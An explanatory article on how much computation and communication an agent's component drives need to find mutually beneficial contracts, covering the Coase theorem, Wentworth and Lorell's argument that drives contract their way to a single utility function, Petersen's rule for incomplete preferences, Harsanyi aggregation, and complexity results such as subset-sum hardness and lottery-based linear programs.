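# The computational cost of finding mutually beneficial trades among an agent's component drives

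## Drives, gains from trade and hard computations

The computational cost of finding mutually beneficial trades among an agent's component drives is the amount of calculation and communication needed to find a deal that every drive would accept. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program. Modelling an agent as several drives assumes that it has parts with different preferences and that its behaviour is whatever those parts agree on. According to an argument in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoners mathematically, the drives will make any change that suits all of them, and will keep making contracts until the whole agent behaves as though it had a single goal. But the drives have to find these contracts first, which may take a lot of calculation and communication even if none of them lies, cheats or stalls.

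### Three drives and one evening

A person with a free evening might have three drives, for rest, curiosity and company. A drive, which some writers call a subagent, is a component of an agent and has its own preferences over what the whole agent does. The whole person is the composite agent, whose choices result from the drives acting together. The drives share one body, so they must also share a joint plan, meaning a complete specification of what the composite agent does. Here are five joint plans, with invented figures for how much each drive likes them.

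| Joint plan | Rest | Curiosity | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa and phone (status quo) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Early night with a book | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Lecture, then dinner with friends | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Friend over for a documentary, bed by ten | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Party | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The figures are utilities. A higher number is better for that drive, and the value of a gamble to a drive is its average utility. The table gives no way to compare utilities between columns, so a 6 for company can't be treated as equal to a 6 for rest.

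The status quo is the joint plan that takes effect if the drives agree on nothing, in this case the sofa. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one drive better off and none worse off. The documentary is a Pareto improvement on the sofa because all three numbers rise. The early night is not, because company drops from 1 to 0, and neither is the lecture, because rest drops from 4 to 1. But a coin toss between the early night and the lecture gives the drives 4.5, 6 and 4 on average, which is better than the sofa for all of them. This is why a contract, a binding agreement among drives about future choices, may include a random element. The agreement has to be binding because rest would prefer the sofa if the coin toss selected the lecture.

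Suppose now that the person changes plans only when no drive ranks the new plan below the old one. This person has no ranking between the early night and the lecture, because the drive for rest favours the early night and the other two drives favour the lecture. This differs from a tie because if the plans were equally good, a slightly better book would make the early night the better plan, whereas here the drive for company would still favour the lecture. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, without treating them as equally good, are called incomplete.

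Expected-utility coherence is a stricter standard, which requires an agent to choose as if it were maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function. One way to build such a function from drives is to multiply each drive's utility by a fixed weight and add the results. With equal weights, the lecture scores highest with 17, and the documentary scores 16. If rest counts double, the documentary scores highest with 21, followed by the early night with 20 and the lecture with 18. An agent that keeps to either set of weights is coherent. The person who moves only by unanimous consent has no such weights, and will stay with either the early night or the lecture if they start there.

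### The Coase theorem

The economic idea behind the expectation that drives will trade is economist Ronald Coase's theorem. Roughly, if transaction costs are nil, bargaining reaches an efficient outcome, one from which no further Pareto improvement is possible. Coase illustrated this in a 1960 article with a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If bargaining costs nothing, the two will agree on the number of cattle that maximises the value of their joint output, whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the damage.

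Economists dispute the exact statement of the Coase theorem. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) finds dozens of versions, many inconsistent with one another, and no generally accepted formal proof. An earlier survey, *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe 1998), sorts the versions into two families. The weak theorem contains only the efficiency claim, while the strong theorem adds invariance, the claim that the final allocation is the same whoever holds the rights at the start. In the version Medema defends as valid, efficiency follows from rational agents and zero transaction costs. Invariance also requires restrictions on the shape of the utility functions (roughly, that being richer or poorer does not change which allocation is efficient) and agents whose wealth does not limit how strongly they can register what they value.

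Among drives, the status quo plays the role of the initial rights, and the evening example shows that invariance can fail while efficiency holds. If the default is the sofa, all the drives can gain by moving to the documentary. If the default had been the early night, rest would already get 8, which no other plan or lottery can match, so the person would stay in with the book. The two defaults lead to quite different evenings, both efficient. Money might have helped, because company could have paid rest to give way, but drives have nothing obvious to offer each other except changes to the plan. The weak theorem therefore matters most for a composite agent.

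Even the weak theorem is less secure with three parties than with two. Medema recounts an example that the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published in 1981, in which factories A and B pollute a third firm, C. Together, the three can make $40,000. A and B alone can make $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. A three-way deal is stable only if each pair receives at least what it could make on its own. These three requirements add up to $82,000 but count every firm twice, so the firms would need $41,000 in total, $1,000 more than they have to share. Under any division, some pair could therefore make more by breaking away, and if bargaining is free, the firms can keep breaking away forever. Coase replied that the parties could sign binding contracts with penalty clauses, and Peter Bernholz later proved that binding contracts ensure an efficient result under certain conditions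 on preferences. The problem may also be uncommon. Medema cites a calculation by Alex Robson that the theorem holds five times out of six if all payoffs are equally likely.

### What counts as a transaction cost

Much of the disagreement over the theorem is about what "transaction costs" covers. If the term covers only things like paperwork and the trouble of arranging a meeting, the theorem is false, because strategic behaviour can still prevent a deal. Vendrov and Stowers give the widest reading, "anything that gets in the way of signing contracts between willing participants", and admit that it makes the theorem close to trivial. Medema also reads the term widely and is untroubled by the charge of tautology, arguing that every provable theorem is a tautology.

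A useful middle course is to list the costs by the stage of the exchange at which they arise. Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, gives three kinds:

- search and information costs, which the parties bear in finding each other and learning what is on offer;
- bargaining and decision costs, which they bear in settling the terms;
- policing and enforcement costs, which they bear in making sure that everyone keeps to the deal.

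All three have counterparts in the evening. Somebody has to think of the documentary. The drives have to agree on it, perhaps after the drive for company has insisted on the party. The friend then has to go home at ten o'clock, even though curiosity favors another episode.

Dahlman then argues that the three kinds are really one, since each is a loss of resources due to imperfect information. That simplification may help for most economic purposes, but it hides the computation needed to find a trade. If every drive's complete utility function were known, no information would be missing in the ordinary sense, but someone would still have to work out which plan to choose, much as a chess player who knows all the rules still has to find the move. Medema makes costless information a condition of the theorem, and the efficiency claim follows only if that information includes the results of this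 computation.

A thought experiment isolates this cost. It assumes that the drives answer any question about their preferences truthfully and that any contract they sign is enforced automatically. It also assumes that they don't haggle, so a drive accepts any contract that leaves it better off than the status quo, and does not hold out for a larger share or break away to form a rival pact. These assumptions remove all policing costs and the bargaining half of Dahlman's second kind of cost. The remaining cost is search, meaning the computation and communication that go into finding a contract. This is broader than Dahlman's "search", which is mostly about locating a trading partner, because drives in one head already have their partners but still have to find a plan.

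The thought experiment excludes a well-known economic reason why bargains fail, which is that each side gains by misstating its valuation. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer of a single indivisible object, each of whom knows only their own valuation of it. They proved that if the ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value within each range has some chance of occurring, no procedure that both would enter willingly can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. When both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best available procedure transfers the object only if the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the seller does. It therefore misses seven in every sixteen worthwhile trades, all with gains below 0.25. This loss would remain even if both sides could compute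 anything instantly. Computation is a separate obstacle, because drives that tell the whole truth may still miss a deal when working it out takes too long.

Dahlman's view of transaction costs gives a reason not to call the result a failure. If these costs count as constraints, he argues, an unwanted side effect remains only when the transaction costs of removing it exceed the benefit, so the outcome is already optimal. By that reasoning, a person who stays on the sofa because a better evening would take too much planning has made the best available choice. This may well be right about welfare, but it doesn't establish coherence. An agent can do as well as its transaction costs allow and still make choices that fit no single utility function over evenings.

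### How fast the work grows

Five plans can be compared in a table without an algorithm. A realistic joint plan involves more choices, such as whether to go out, eat first, invite a particular friend or leave the phone at home. With 30 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, joint plans. At a million plans a second, evaluating them all for one drive would take about 18 minutes. With 60 choices, it would take about 36,500 years.

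This is exponential growth, in which each added feature multiplies the work by a constant. In polynomial growth, the work rises no faster than a fixed power of the number of features, such as its square or cube.

| Features | Square | Cube | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1.05 million |
| 30 | 900 | 27,000 | about 1.07 billion |
| 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | about 1.15 billion billion |

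If every drive valued each feature separately, finding the plan with the highest weighted sum would take only 30 small decisions, one per feature, despite the large number of plans. The search can become hard when features interact, for instance when the lecture is worth attending only if the friend comes too, and the friend will come only if there is dinner. Settling one feature then changes the value of others, and in the worst cases no known method does fundamentally better than trying a great many combinations.

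### P, NP and the other labels

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* describes NP as the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and gives the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but a computer can quickly check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors.

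Deciding whether any joint plan is a Pareto improvement on the status quo is an NP problem, provided that each drive can score a given plan quickly. Once someone proposes the documentary, checking it only requires comparing each drive's score for it with that drive's score for the status quo. Showing that no improvement is left is harder, because no single plan can establish this and in general there is no known short proof. A composite agent may therefore be able to recognise every good deal it is offered but have no practical way to tell whether any remain.

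A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this by taking a problem known to be NP-hard and showing how to quickly rewrite any instance of it as an instance of the new problem. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. So no fast general method exists for an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP.

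Some problems need another label because they always have a solution. The standard example is finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, so the problem is to find one. PPAD is the class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a particular kind of argument, which can be pictured as following a one-way path from its start through an enormous network. The path cannot loop back or go on for ever, so it must end somewhere, but reaching the end may take exponentially many steps. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which no known method does quickly in general.

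All of these labels describe the worst case, the input of a given size on which a method takes longest. An NP-hardness proof means that every fast method fails on some inputs, if P and NP differ. It doesn't show how many such inputs there are or whether they come up in practice.

One way to deal with a problem that is too hard to solve exactly is to accept a plan that is good but may not be the best. A method's approximation ratio is the share of the best possible value that it guarantees on every input. In the evening example, a method with ratio 0.7 for the equally weighted sum might return the party, which scores 12 against the lecture's 17. But the party gives rest 0, while the sofa gives it 4, so a plan with a good approximation to the best total can still leave one drive worse off than it would be without the deal.

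Hardness claims of this kind are conditional, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal mathematical conjecture from the looser idea that whatever is easy to verify is easy to compute. The proofs depend on the formal conjecture, which Quanta Magazine still described as open on 3 December 2026. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put the chance of this at 96 per cent. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such problems must be, and raised it a point when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. PPAD-hardness also assumes that no fast method for Nash equilibrium exists. That assumption would be false if P equalled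 NP, but it could be false even if they differ. Lower bounds on communication need neither assumption, because they concern how many bits the drives must exchange, however much each drive can compute.

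## The argument that drives will contract their way to one utility function

The prediction that drives will keep trading until the whole agent has a single goal came from a change in Wentworth's view. Wentworth (2019) had argued in *Why Subagents?* that a group of drives can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. Exploiting an agent here means leading it through a series of trades, each of which it accepts, that leaves it back where it started but poorer. This works only if the agent's preferences are circular. An agent that won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni, has no such circle.

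Wentworth models this agent as a committee whose members must all consent to any change. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will move from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but never from one topping to the other. Any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options match the behaviour of some such committee, though it may need many members. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that suffices the order dimension of the preferences, and it is 1 only if the agent has a complete ranking.

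The main real-world example was a financial market. Traders compete away any chance to drain money from it, yet how it responds to a given offer depends on which traders hold the wealth. The traders never vote to redistribute that wealth among themselves, so two markets with identical prices can respond differently to the same offer. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single utility maximiser whose choices would match the market's.

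Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that sensible traders would not stop there. Two offers may each leave one trader slightly worse off and another much better off. The trader who would lose refuses each offer on its own, but if the traders agree beforehand to accept both, they can all end up better off. Wentworth had missed this because the traders in his model could swap goods but could not sign contracts. He accepted the objection, and in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) turned it into an argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. They wrote it up more than a year after Soares objected, prompted by a proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems shutdownable. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes an updated version of that proposal.

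### Two vetoes and a pizza

John and David, named after the two authors, have to share a pizza. Their utilities are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They start with cheese and receive three offers, each to swap their current topping for a randomly chosen one. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping.

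As a pair, the two men have no ranking between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. No utility function can represent this. If "no ranking" meant "equally good", mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when one option is preferred to another and a third is unranked against both.

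The vetoes block swaps that would together benefit both men. When the pair have mushroom and are offered anchovy, John refuses because his utility would drop from 2 to 1. When they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David refuses because his would drop from 3 to 2. Suppose that before any offers come, John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. If each swap then becomes more likely by 0.1, the first lowers John's expected utility by 0.1 and raises David's by 0.2, while the second raises John's by 0.2 and lowers David's by 0.1. Each man's expected utility rises by 0.1 overall. The probability of anchovy stays the same, and 0.1 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

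But the two swaps may not come up equally often. With these utilities, John loses if the move to anchovy happens more than twice as often as the move to pepperoni, and David loses if the move to pepperoni happens more than twice as often as the move to anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomise the contract. As soon as it is signed, a random draw determines whether each veto lapses, with the probabilities set so that anchovy is exactly as likely as it was without the contract.

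If each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings and an offer of the current topping changes nothing, John's veto is certain to lapse and David's lapses with probability 7/9.

| Final pizza | No contract | Both vetoes lapse | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Mushroom | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Anchovy | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.168 |
| Pepperoni | 0.232 | 0.296 | 0.280 |
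| Sausage | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| John's average utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |
| David's average utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |

In this case both men would gain even without the random draw, although John would gain two and a half times as much as David. The draw matters more when the offers are so unequal that a contract without it would leave one of them worse off.

### From one contract to a single ranking

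The general argument has three premises:

1. If the drives' joint preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract, possibly a random one, would improve the outcome for all of them.
2. Drives adopt contracts that do this.
3. Preferences that are not strongly incomplete amount to a utility function.

Therefore, strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, and the drives will stop making contracts only when the whole agent maximises a utility function.

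The proof that an improving contract exists follows the pizza example. Suppose every drive prefers B to A, and C is unranked against both. The contract adds a preference for C over A with probability *p*, and a preference for B over C with probability *q*. Raising *p* makes C more frequent, and raising *q* makes it less frequent. If C is less frequent than it originally was when both are 1, *q* can be lowered while *p* stays at 1. If C is more frequent, *p* can be lowered while *q* stays at 1. Because the frequency of C changes continuously, it must return to its original value at some point during the adjustment. At that point, some probability has moved from A to B, provided that the relevant offers have some chance of turning up.

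To build the utility function, Wentworth and Lorell sort the options into groups with no ranked pairs inside them. Suppose that S and S′ share a group, T is in another, and the agent prefers S to T. If S′ and T were unranked, S′ would be unranked against both S and T, which is strong incompleteness. So the agent must rank S′ against T. It must prefer S′, because if it preferred T to S′, it would also prefer S to S′, and members of the same group are unranked. Whole groups are therefore ranked against each other, and a group's rank can serve as its utility. In the pizza example, the random draw leads to the ranking sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese with probability 7/9. Otherwise David keeps the veto, and pepperoni and anchovy share second place.

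A ranking of finished pizzas is weaker than expected-utility coherence, which also covers gambles. The argument has other gaps, most of which Wentworth and Lorell point out. Their drives look only one step ahead when they answer an offer but far ahead when they sign a contract. This makes sense if evolution or a designer arranges the contracts. Otherwise, the drives should value each pizza partly for what they could later exchange it for. Those values change with time and new information, so the contract would have to fix a policy instead of a ranking. The drives might also disagree about which offers are coming, in which case there may be no odds that suit them all, although disagreement also gives them reasons to bet with each other.

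### Who finds the contract

None of the three premises accounts for the work of finding a contract. The proof that a contract exists starts from a triple A, B and C that someone has already chosen. The second premise assumes that drives adopt improving contracts, but they can adopt only the contracts they know about. Wentworth and Lorell don't include the work of finding contracts in their own list of problems, though they remark that outsiders could earn a share of the gains by arranging contracts.

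The omission is harmless for a short list of options, because the drives can check every triple. There are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples among *n* options, so five toppings make 10 triples and a thousand options make about 166 million. A computer checking a million triples a second would finish the larger list in under three minutes. Once it has a triple, it can find the right probability by repeated halving, as long as it can estimate how often each outcome occurs.

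When joint plans are built from features, checking every triple soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 plans and about 178 million triples, which would take only three minutes to check. With 20 features, checking would take about 6,000 years, and with 30, more than six trillion years. Exhaustive checking is a crude method, and if strongly incomplete triples are common, the drives may find one by looking at a few plans at random. But the argument's conclusion applies only when no strongly incomplete triple is left, and if each contract dealt with a single triple, the drives would need an astronomical number of contracts.

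A cleverer contract could fill all the gaps at once by giving each drive a fixed weight. The agent could then compare any two plans by adding up weighted utilities, which takes little computation. The difficult part would be getting the drives to agree to the weights. In the evening example, equal weights led to the lecture, which drops rest from 4 to 1, while doubling the weight on rest led to the documentary, which every drive prefers to the sofa. Which weights the drive for rest should accept therefore depends on the plans they lead to, and with 60 features instead of five listed plans, working that out may take a great deal of calculation.

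The pizza model makes it easy to overlook the work of thinking up options, because somebody offers John and David sausage and they only have to accept it. A person planning an evening usually has to think of the documentary before choosing it.

Wentworth and Lorell write that drives free to sign any contract could end up with a dominated arrangement, one that another available arrangement improves on, only through "some kind of bargaining breakdown". In ordinary usage, bargaining breaks down when parties know what is on offer but can't agree on it, as when John insists on letting both vetoes lapse and David insists on the random draw. Drives that never think of a contract haven't begun to bargain over it. One could stretch the phrase to cover them, much as Vendrov and Stowers stretch "transaction costs" to cover whatever prevents a deal, but the claim would then mean little more than that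 drives sign improving contracts unless something stops them. On the ordinary meaning, the claim is false for drives with limited computing power, which may be stuck in a dominated arrangement that they would all gladly leave. Such drives stop contracting when they can't find another improvement, and their preferences may still be strongly incomplete at that point.

### Avoiding dominated choices with incomplete preferences

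Thornley and Sami Petersen raise a different objection to the argument, which applies even if the agent has unlimited computing power. They argue that an agent can avoid dominated choices without having complete preferences.

The usual worry about incomplete preferences is that an agent could trade its way to a worse option. For example, an agent might prefer A to a slightly worse version, A−, and have no ranking between B and either of them. It might then swap A for B and B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. Its preferences permit these swaps but don't require them. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A for B refuses A− and keeps B. Refusing is consistent with its preferences because it doesn't rank A− above B. Thornley concludes that agents can avoid dominated strategies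 while their preferences remain incomplete.

John and David have the opposite problem. Their vetoes never lead them into a loss but do make them miss gains. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, covers both cases with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule considers all its available plans, discards any that is worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. Later, it avoids plans that were worse than some alternative it had earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. With backward induction (reasoning from the last decision to the first), the result also holds under uncertainty.

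In the pizza example, the rule compares whole policies for answering offers. The veto policy gives each man 3.024, and letting both vetoes lapse gives them 3.104 and 3.056, so the rule discards the veto policy. It still permits several others, including one that follows John's ranking throughout and one that follows David's. The pair avoid a dominated policy without deciding that pepperoni is better than anchovy.

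In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In Wentworth's view, the rule therefore hasn't prevented completion, which "happens immediately at timestep zero". Petersen answered that picking one of several acceptable plans is different from preferring it. Given the same options again, the agent might pick another, which an agent with a strict preference would not do. The two then narrowed the question to whether a capable agent's observable choices would still show gaps in its preferences, and left it open.

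Petersen's article also contains theorems about agents that later discover options they hadn't foreseen. If the new choices involve only outcomes already available, the agent's freedom to pick among the acceptable ones doesn't shrink. If new outcomes appear, it can shrink, but only up to a limit. The proof of that limit assumes that if X is ranked against Y, and Y against Z, then X is ranked against Z. Drives will often break this assumption. For example, John and David rank mushroom against sausage and sausage against anchovy, but not mushroom against anchovy. The limit therefore gives little assurance about an agent made of drives, though the result about familiar outcomes still applies.

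Petersen seems right that avoiding dominated choices doesn't logically require a complete ranking, but Wentworth's reply has some mathematical support. If the drives may randomise, any policy that no other policy improves on also maximises some weighted sum of their average utilities. A single choice of policy will therefore always look like a utility maximiser's. The weights can differ between separate problems, which is how gaps in the ranking can remain. But if the policy for one problem helps John and hurts David badly, and the policy for another does the reverse, both can often gain by planning the two problems together with the same weights. How coherent the agent looks then depends on how many of its decisions it plans jointly, and joint planning takes a lot of computation. Petersen's rule also requires a search, because the agent has to find out which plans are dominated before it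 can discard them. The theorems take that comparison for granted.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

The link between unanimity and weighted sums comes from a theorem about societies that Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem applies equally to drives. Suppose that every drive and the whole agent satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory over gambles, and that the agent respects unanimity, preferring one gamble to another whenever all the drives do. Then the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the drives' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

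The reasoning is easiest to follow if we slightly strengthen the unanimity condition, so that the whole agent is also indifferent between two gambles whenever every drive is. The agent's utility can then depend only on the drives' utilities. A fair coin toss between two gambles gives each drive, and the whole agent, the average of its utilities for the two gambles. The function from the drives' utilities to the agent's must therefore preserve averages, and the only functions that always do so are weighted sums plus a constant. Unanimity also means that no weight needs to be negative, because the agent can't count one drive's gain as a loss when no other drive is affected.

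The theorem assumes that the whole agent's preferences are already complete, so it can't prove that drives will become coherent. It describes the utility function they must have if they do. If John's share of the weight is *w* and David's is 1 − *w*, mushroom scores 1 + *w*, pepperoni 2 + *w* and anchovy 3 − 2*w*. Pepperoni beats mushroom whatever *w* is. Anchovy beats pepperoni if *w* is below one third, and loses to mushroom if *w* is above two thirds. Between those values, the ranking is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, which is the same ranking John and David reach when both vetoes lapse. By signing that contract, they in effect agree that neither of them will count more than twice as much as the other.

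An agent with incomplete preferences can be described by a set of utility functions, and it prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), a 2015 result by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon implies that if such an agent respects unanimity among its drives, each function in its set is a weighted sum of the drives' utility functions. Before the contract, John and David allow every value of the weight *w* from 0 to 1. Each contract that fills a gap in their preferences narrows this range, and a fully coherent agent has only one value left.

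Harsanyi's theorem does not select the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms that do, including one that treats all individuals alike. One version of its rule scales each individual's utilities so that the worst possible option counts as 0 and the best as 1, then adds them up. For the five evening plans, this gives the lecture 2.01 and the documentary 1.79, so the rule would choose the lecture, even though the drive for rest prefers the sofa to it. Even when the weights treat the drives evenly, some drives may prefer the status quo. Applying the rule also requires finding each drive's best and worst plans, which is itself a search problem when plans have many interacting features.

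If an agent departs only slightly from its drives' unanimous preferences, its utility function must still be close to a weighted sum of theirs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) allows the agent to prefer one plan to another when no drive does, but by at most some amount ε on the agent's own utility scale. The agent's utility function then lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum at every point. An agent that overlooks only small unanimous improvements could therefore be nearly coherent. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has a utility function. Drives that haven't found their contracts may leave the agent with no ranking between some plans, and the theorem doesn't limit how many such gaps there are.

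Differences in belief are a bigger problem for this argument. Peitler and Schlag recall a result by the economist Philippe Mongin that when individuals disagree about probabilities as well as tastes, a group in general can't both respect unanimity and maximise expected utility with a single set of beliefs. Two drives that disagree about the chance of rain may both accept a bet on it, and repeated bets of this kind can make the agent as a whole less coherent.

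If the drives share their beliefs, completing the agent's preferences means setting a weight for each drive's utility and then maximising the weighted sum. Comparing two plans with fixed weights takes a few multiplications and additions, but finding the best plan is NP-hard in general when the drives' utilities depend on combinations of features.

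## Finding a deal that beats the status quo

Interacting features can make the best plan hard to find. The search can also be hard when features don't interact and each drive adds up the values of separate items. This is because a good plan must also leave no drive worse off than it is under the status quo.

Finding some efficient plan is often trivial. The agent can let one drive decide everything, which also makes the agent coherent with little computation. If that drive has a single favourite plan, any change would make it worse off, so the plan is efficient. When each drive's values for the items add up, giving each item to the drive that values it most also produces an efficient plan. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) points out that an efficient plan must exist whenever the number of plans is finite.

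*Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (de Keijzer, 2008) proves that checking whether a particular plan is efficient is coNP-complete, even when values simply add up. This means the problem is as hard as any other whose "no" answers a computer can check quickly. Only a "no" answer is known to have a short proof, and no fast general method for the problem exists unless P equals NP.

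Finding an efficient plan that leaves no drive worse off than the status quo is at least as hard as checking whether a given plan is efficient. Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) give a short argument for this in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*. If a fast method existed for finding such plans, one could check any plan for efficiency by running the method with that plan as the status quo. The plan is efficient exactly when no drive's utility rises in the result.

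### A swap that needs exactly 7

Suppose a person's free time is split into blocks, each held by drive A or drive B. The drive that holds a block decides how the person spends it, and a drive's utility is the total value of its blocks. Drive A holds one block, worth 7 to A and 7.5 to B. Drive B holds four blocks, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to either drive.

If A keeps its block, B would have to give blocks away for nothing, which it would refuse to do. If A gives up its block, A needs at least 7 in return, and B will give at most 7.5. B's blocks all have whole-number values, so B would have to give exactly 7. But the only totals B can offer are 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24, 26 and 29, and none of these is 7. The status quo is therefore efficient, even though B values A's block more than A does.

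The same construction works for any target and any list of whole numbers. If A's block is worth T to A and T + 0.5 to B, a deal exists only if some of B's blocks add up to exactly T. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, and it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). A fast general method for detecting whether a deal exists would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly. Aziz and colleagues use nearly the same example, with a target of half the total value of B's items. The two drives in their example disagree only about the value of a single item, and by a tiny amount.

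For two drives, though, this hardness depends on very precise values. An algorithm can list the reachable totals instead of the bundles, adding one block at a time and merging duplicates. Sixty blocks form about 1.15 billion billion bundles, but if each block has a whole-number value of at most 100, there are at most 6,001 different totals. The list becomes unmanageable only when the values have many digits, and a drive for curiosity is unlikely to value an afternoon that precisely.

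Extra drives are a more serious problem. Aziz and colleagues extend the list method to any fixed number of drives, but the list must record a utility for every drive. For 60 blocks worth at most 100 each, their upper bound on the list's length is about 36 million entries with two drives and about 6 × 10^37 with ten. The list is much shorter for two drives that agree on nearly all the values, as in the example. When the number of drives has no limit, checking efficiency is coNP-complete even if each drive starts with only two items, or if only three different values occur.

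The proof for three values converts a logic puzzle into a market. The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true", that must all be met at once. In the market, one drive stands for "p is true" and another for "p is false". Each holds tokens for the conditions that its setting would meet, and will trade them only for a certain prize. Each pair has only one prize, so only one of the two drives can trade. Each condition also has its own drive, which will exchange its item for any token that meets the condition. Another drive will give up its item only for all of the condition drives' items, and the drive holding the prizes will release them only for that last item. No smaller group of these drives can make a deal on its own, so either the whole chain of trades goes through or none of it does. It can go through only if the puzzle has a solution.

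Some simpler cases are easy. If each drive holds one item, it is enough to search for a ring of drives in which each would accept the next one's item in exchange for its own. A similar search works when every drive values each item more than all the items it ranks lower combined. Aziz and colleagues also give a fast method for when every item has one of two values.

### What a lottery changes

The only obstacle to a deal between A and B is that B can't offer exactly 7. If they can randomise, B can offer the 8 with probability 0.75 and the 5 with probability 0.25, which is worth 7.25 on average.

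| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 7 | 29 |
| A's block for the 5 | 5 | 31.5 |
| A's block for the 8 | 8 | 28.5 |
| Lottery between the two swaps | 7.25 | 29.25 |

Each drive gains 0.25, and the contract holds A to the deal if the draw goes against it.

On a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, each plan is a point. A lottery between two plans can reach any point on the straight line between them. Lotteries therefore make the set of reachable points convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. The subset-sum problem was hard because the drives had to find a plan whose point fell in a narrow region, and the points were scattered. With lotteries, they can reach that region by adjusting a probability.

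*Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) shows that this check is easier when agents can share items. If an agent's values for items add up, three quarters of an item is worth the same to it as a 0.75 probability of getting the whole item. Checking whether a division is efficient then takes a number of steps proportional to *nm*(*n* + *m*) for *n* agents and *m* items. For two drives and 60 blocks, that product is 7,440.

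Their method compares exchange rates, so it never has to find a bundle with an exact total. A's block is worth seven eighths of the 8-block to A and fifteen sixteenths of it to B, so both gain at a price between the two rates. With more drives, the method looks for rings of trades that leave no drive worse off and have something left over.

Such a deal also needs little randomness. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi recall a result that when all the items are desirable, *n* agents can reach any efficient set of utilities with at most *n* − 1 sharings, where an item split between two agents counts as one sharing. Two drives therefore need to randomise over at most one block. For example, B could give up the 3 for certain and the 5 with probability 0.85, which also comes to 7.25.

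If drives value items separately and can use lotteries, they can quickly find an improvement whenever one exists. This weakens the case that search costs keep drives from trading. The contracts in Wentworth and Lorell's argument already include random draws, so the subset-sum example is not an objection to their argument.

### Lotteries over too many plans

When features interact, the drives need a lottery over whole joint plans. They can look for one with a linear program, which maximises a weighted total of some variables subject to limits that are also weighted totals. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. Here, the variables are the probabilities of the plans, along with a guaranteed gain *g*. The probabilities must add up to 1, each drive's expected utility must be at least *g* above its status quo, and the program makes *g* as large as possible. (A similar program,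 which maximises the total gain while no drive loses, covers deals that benefit only some of the drives.)

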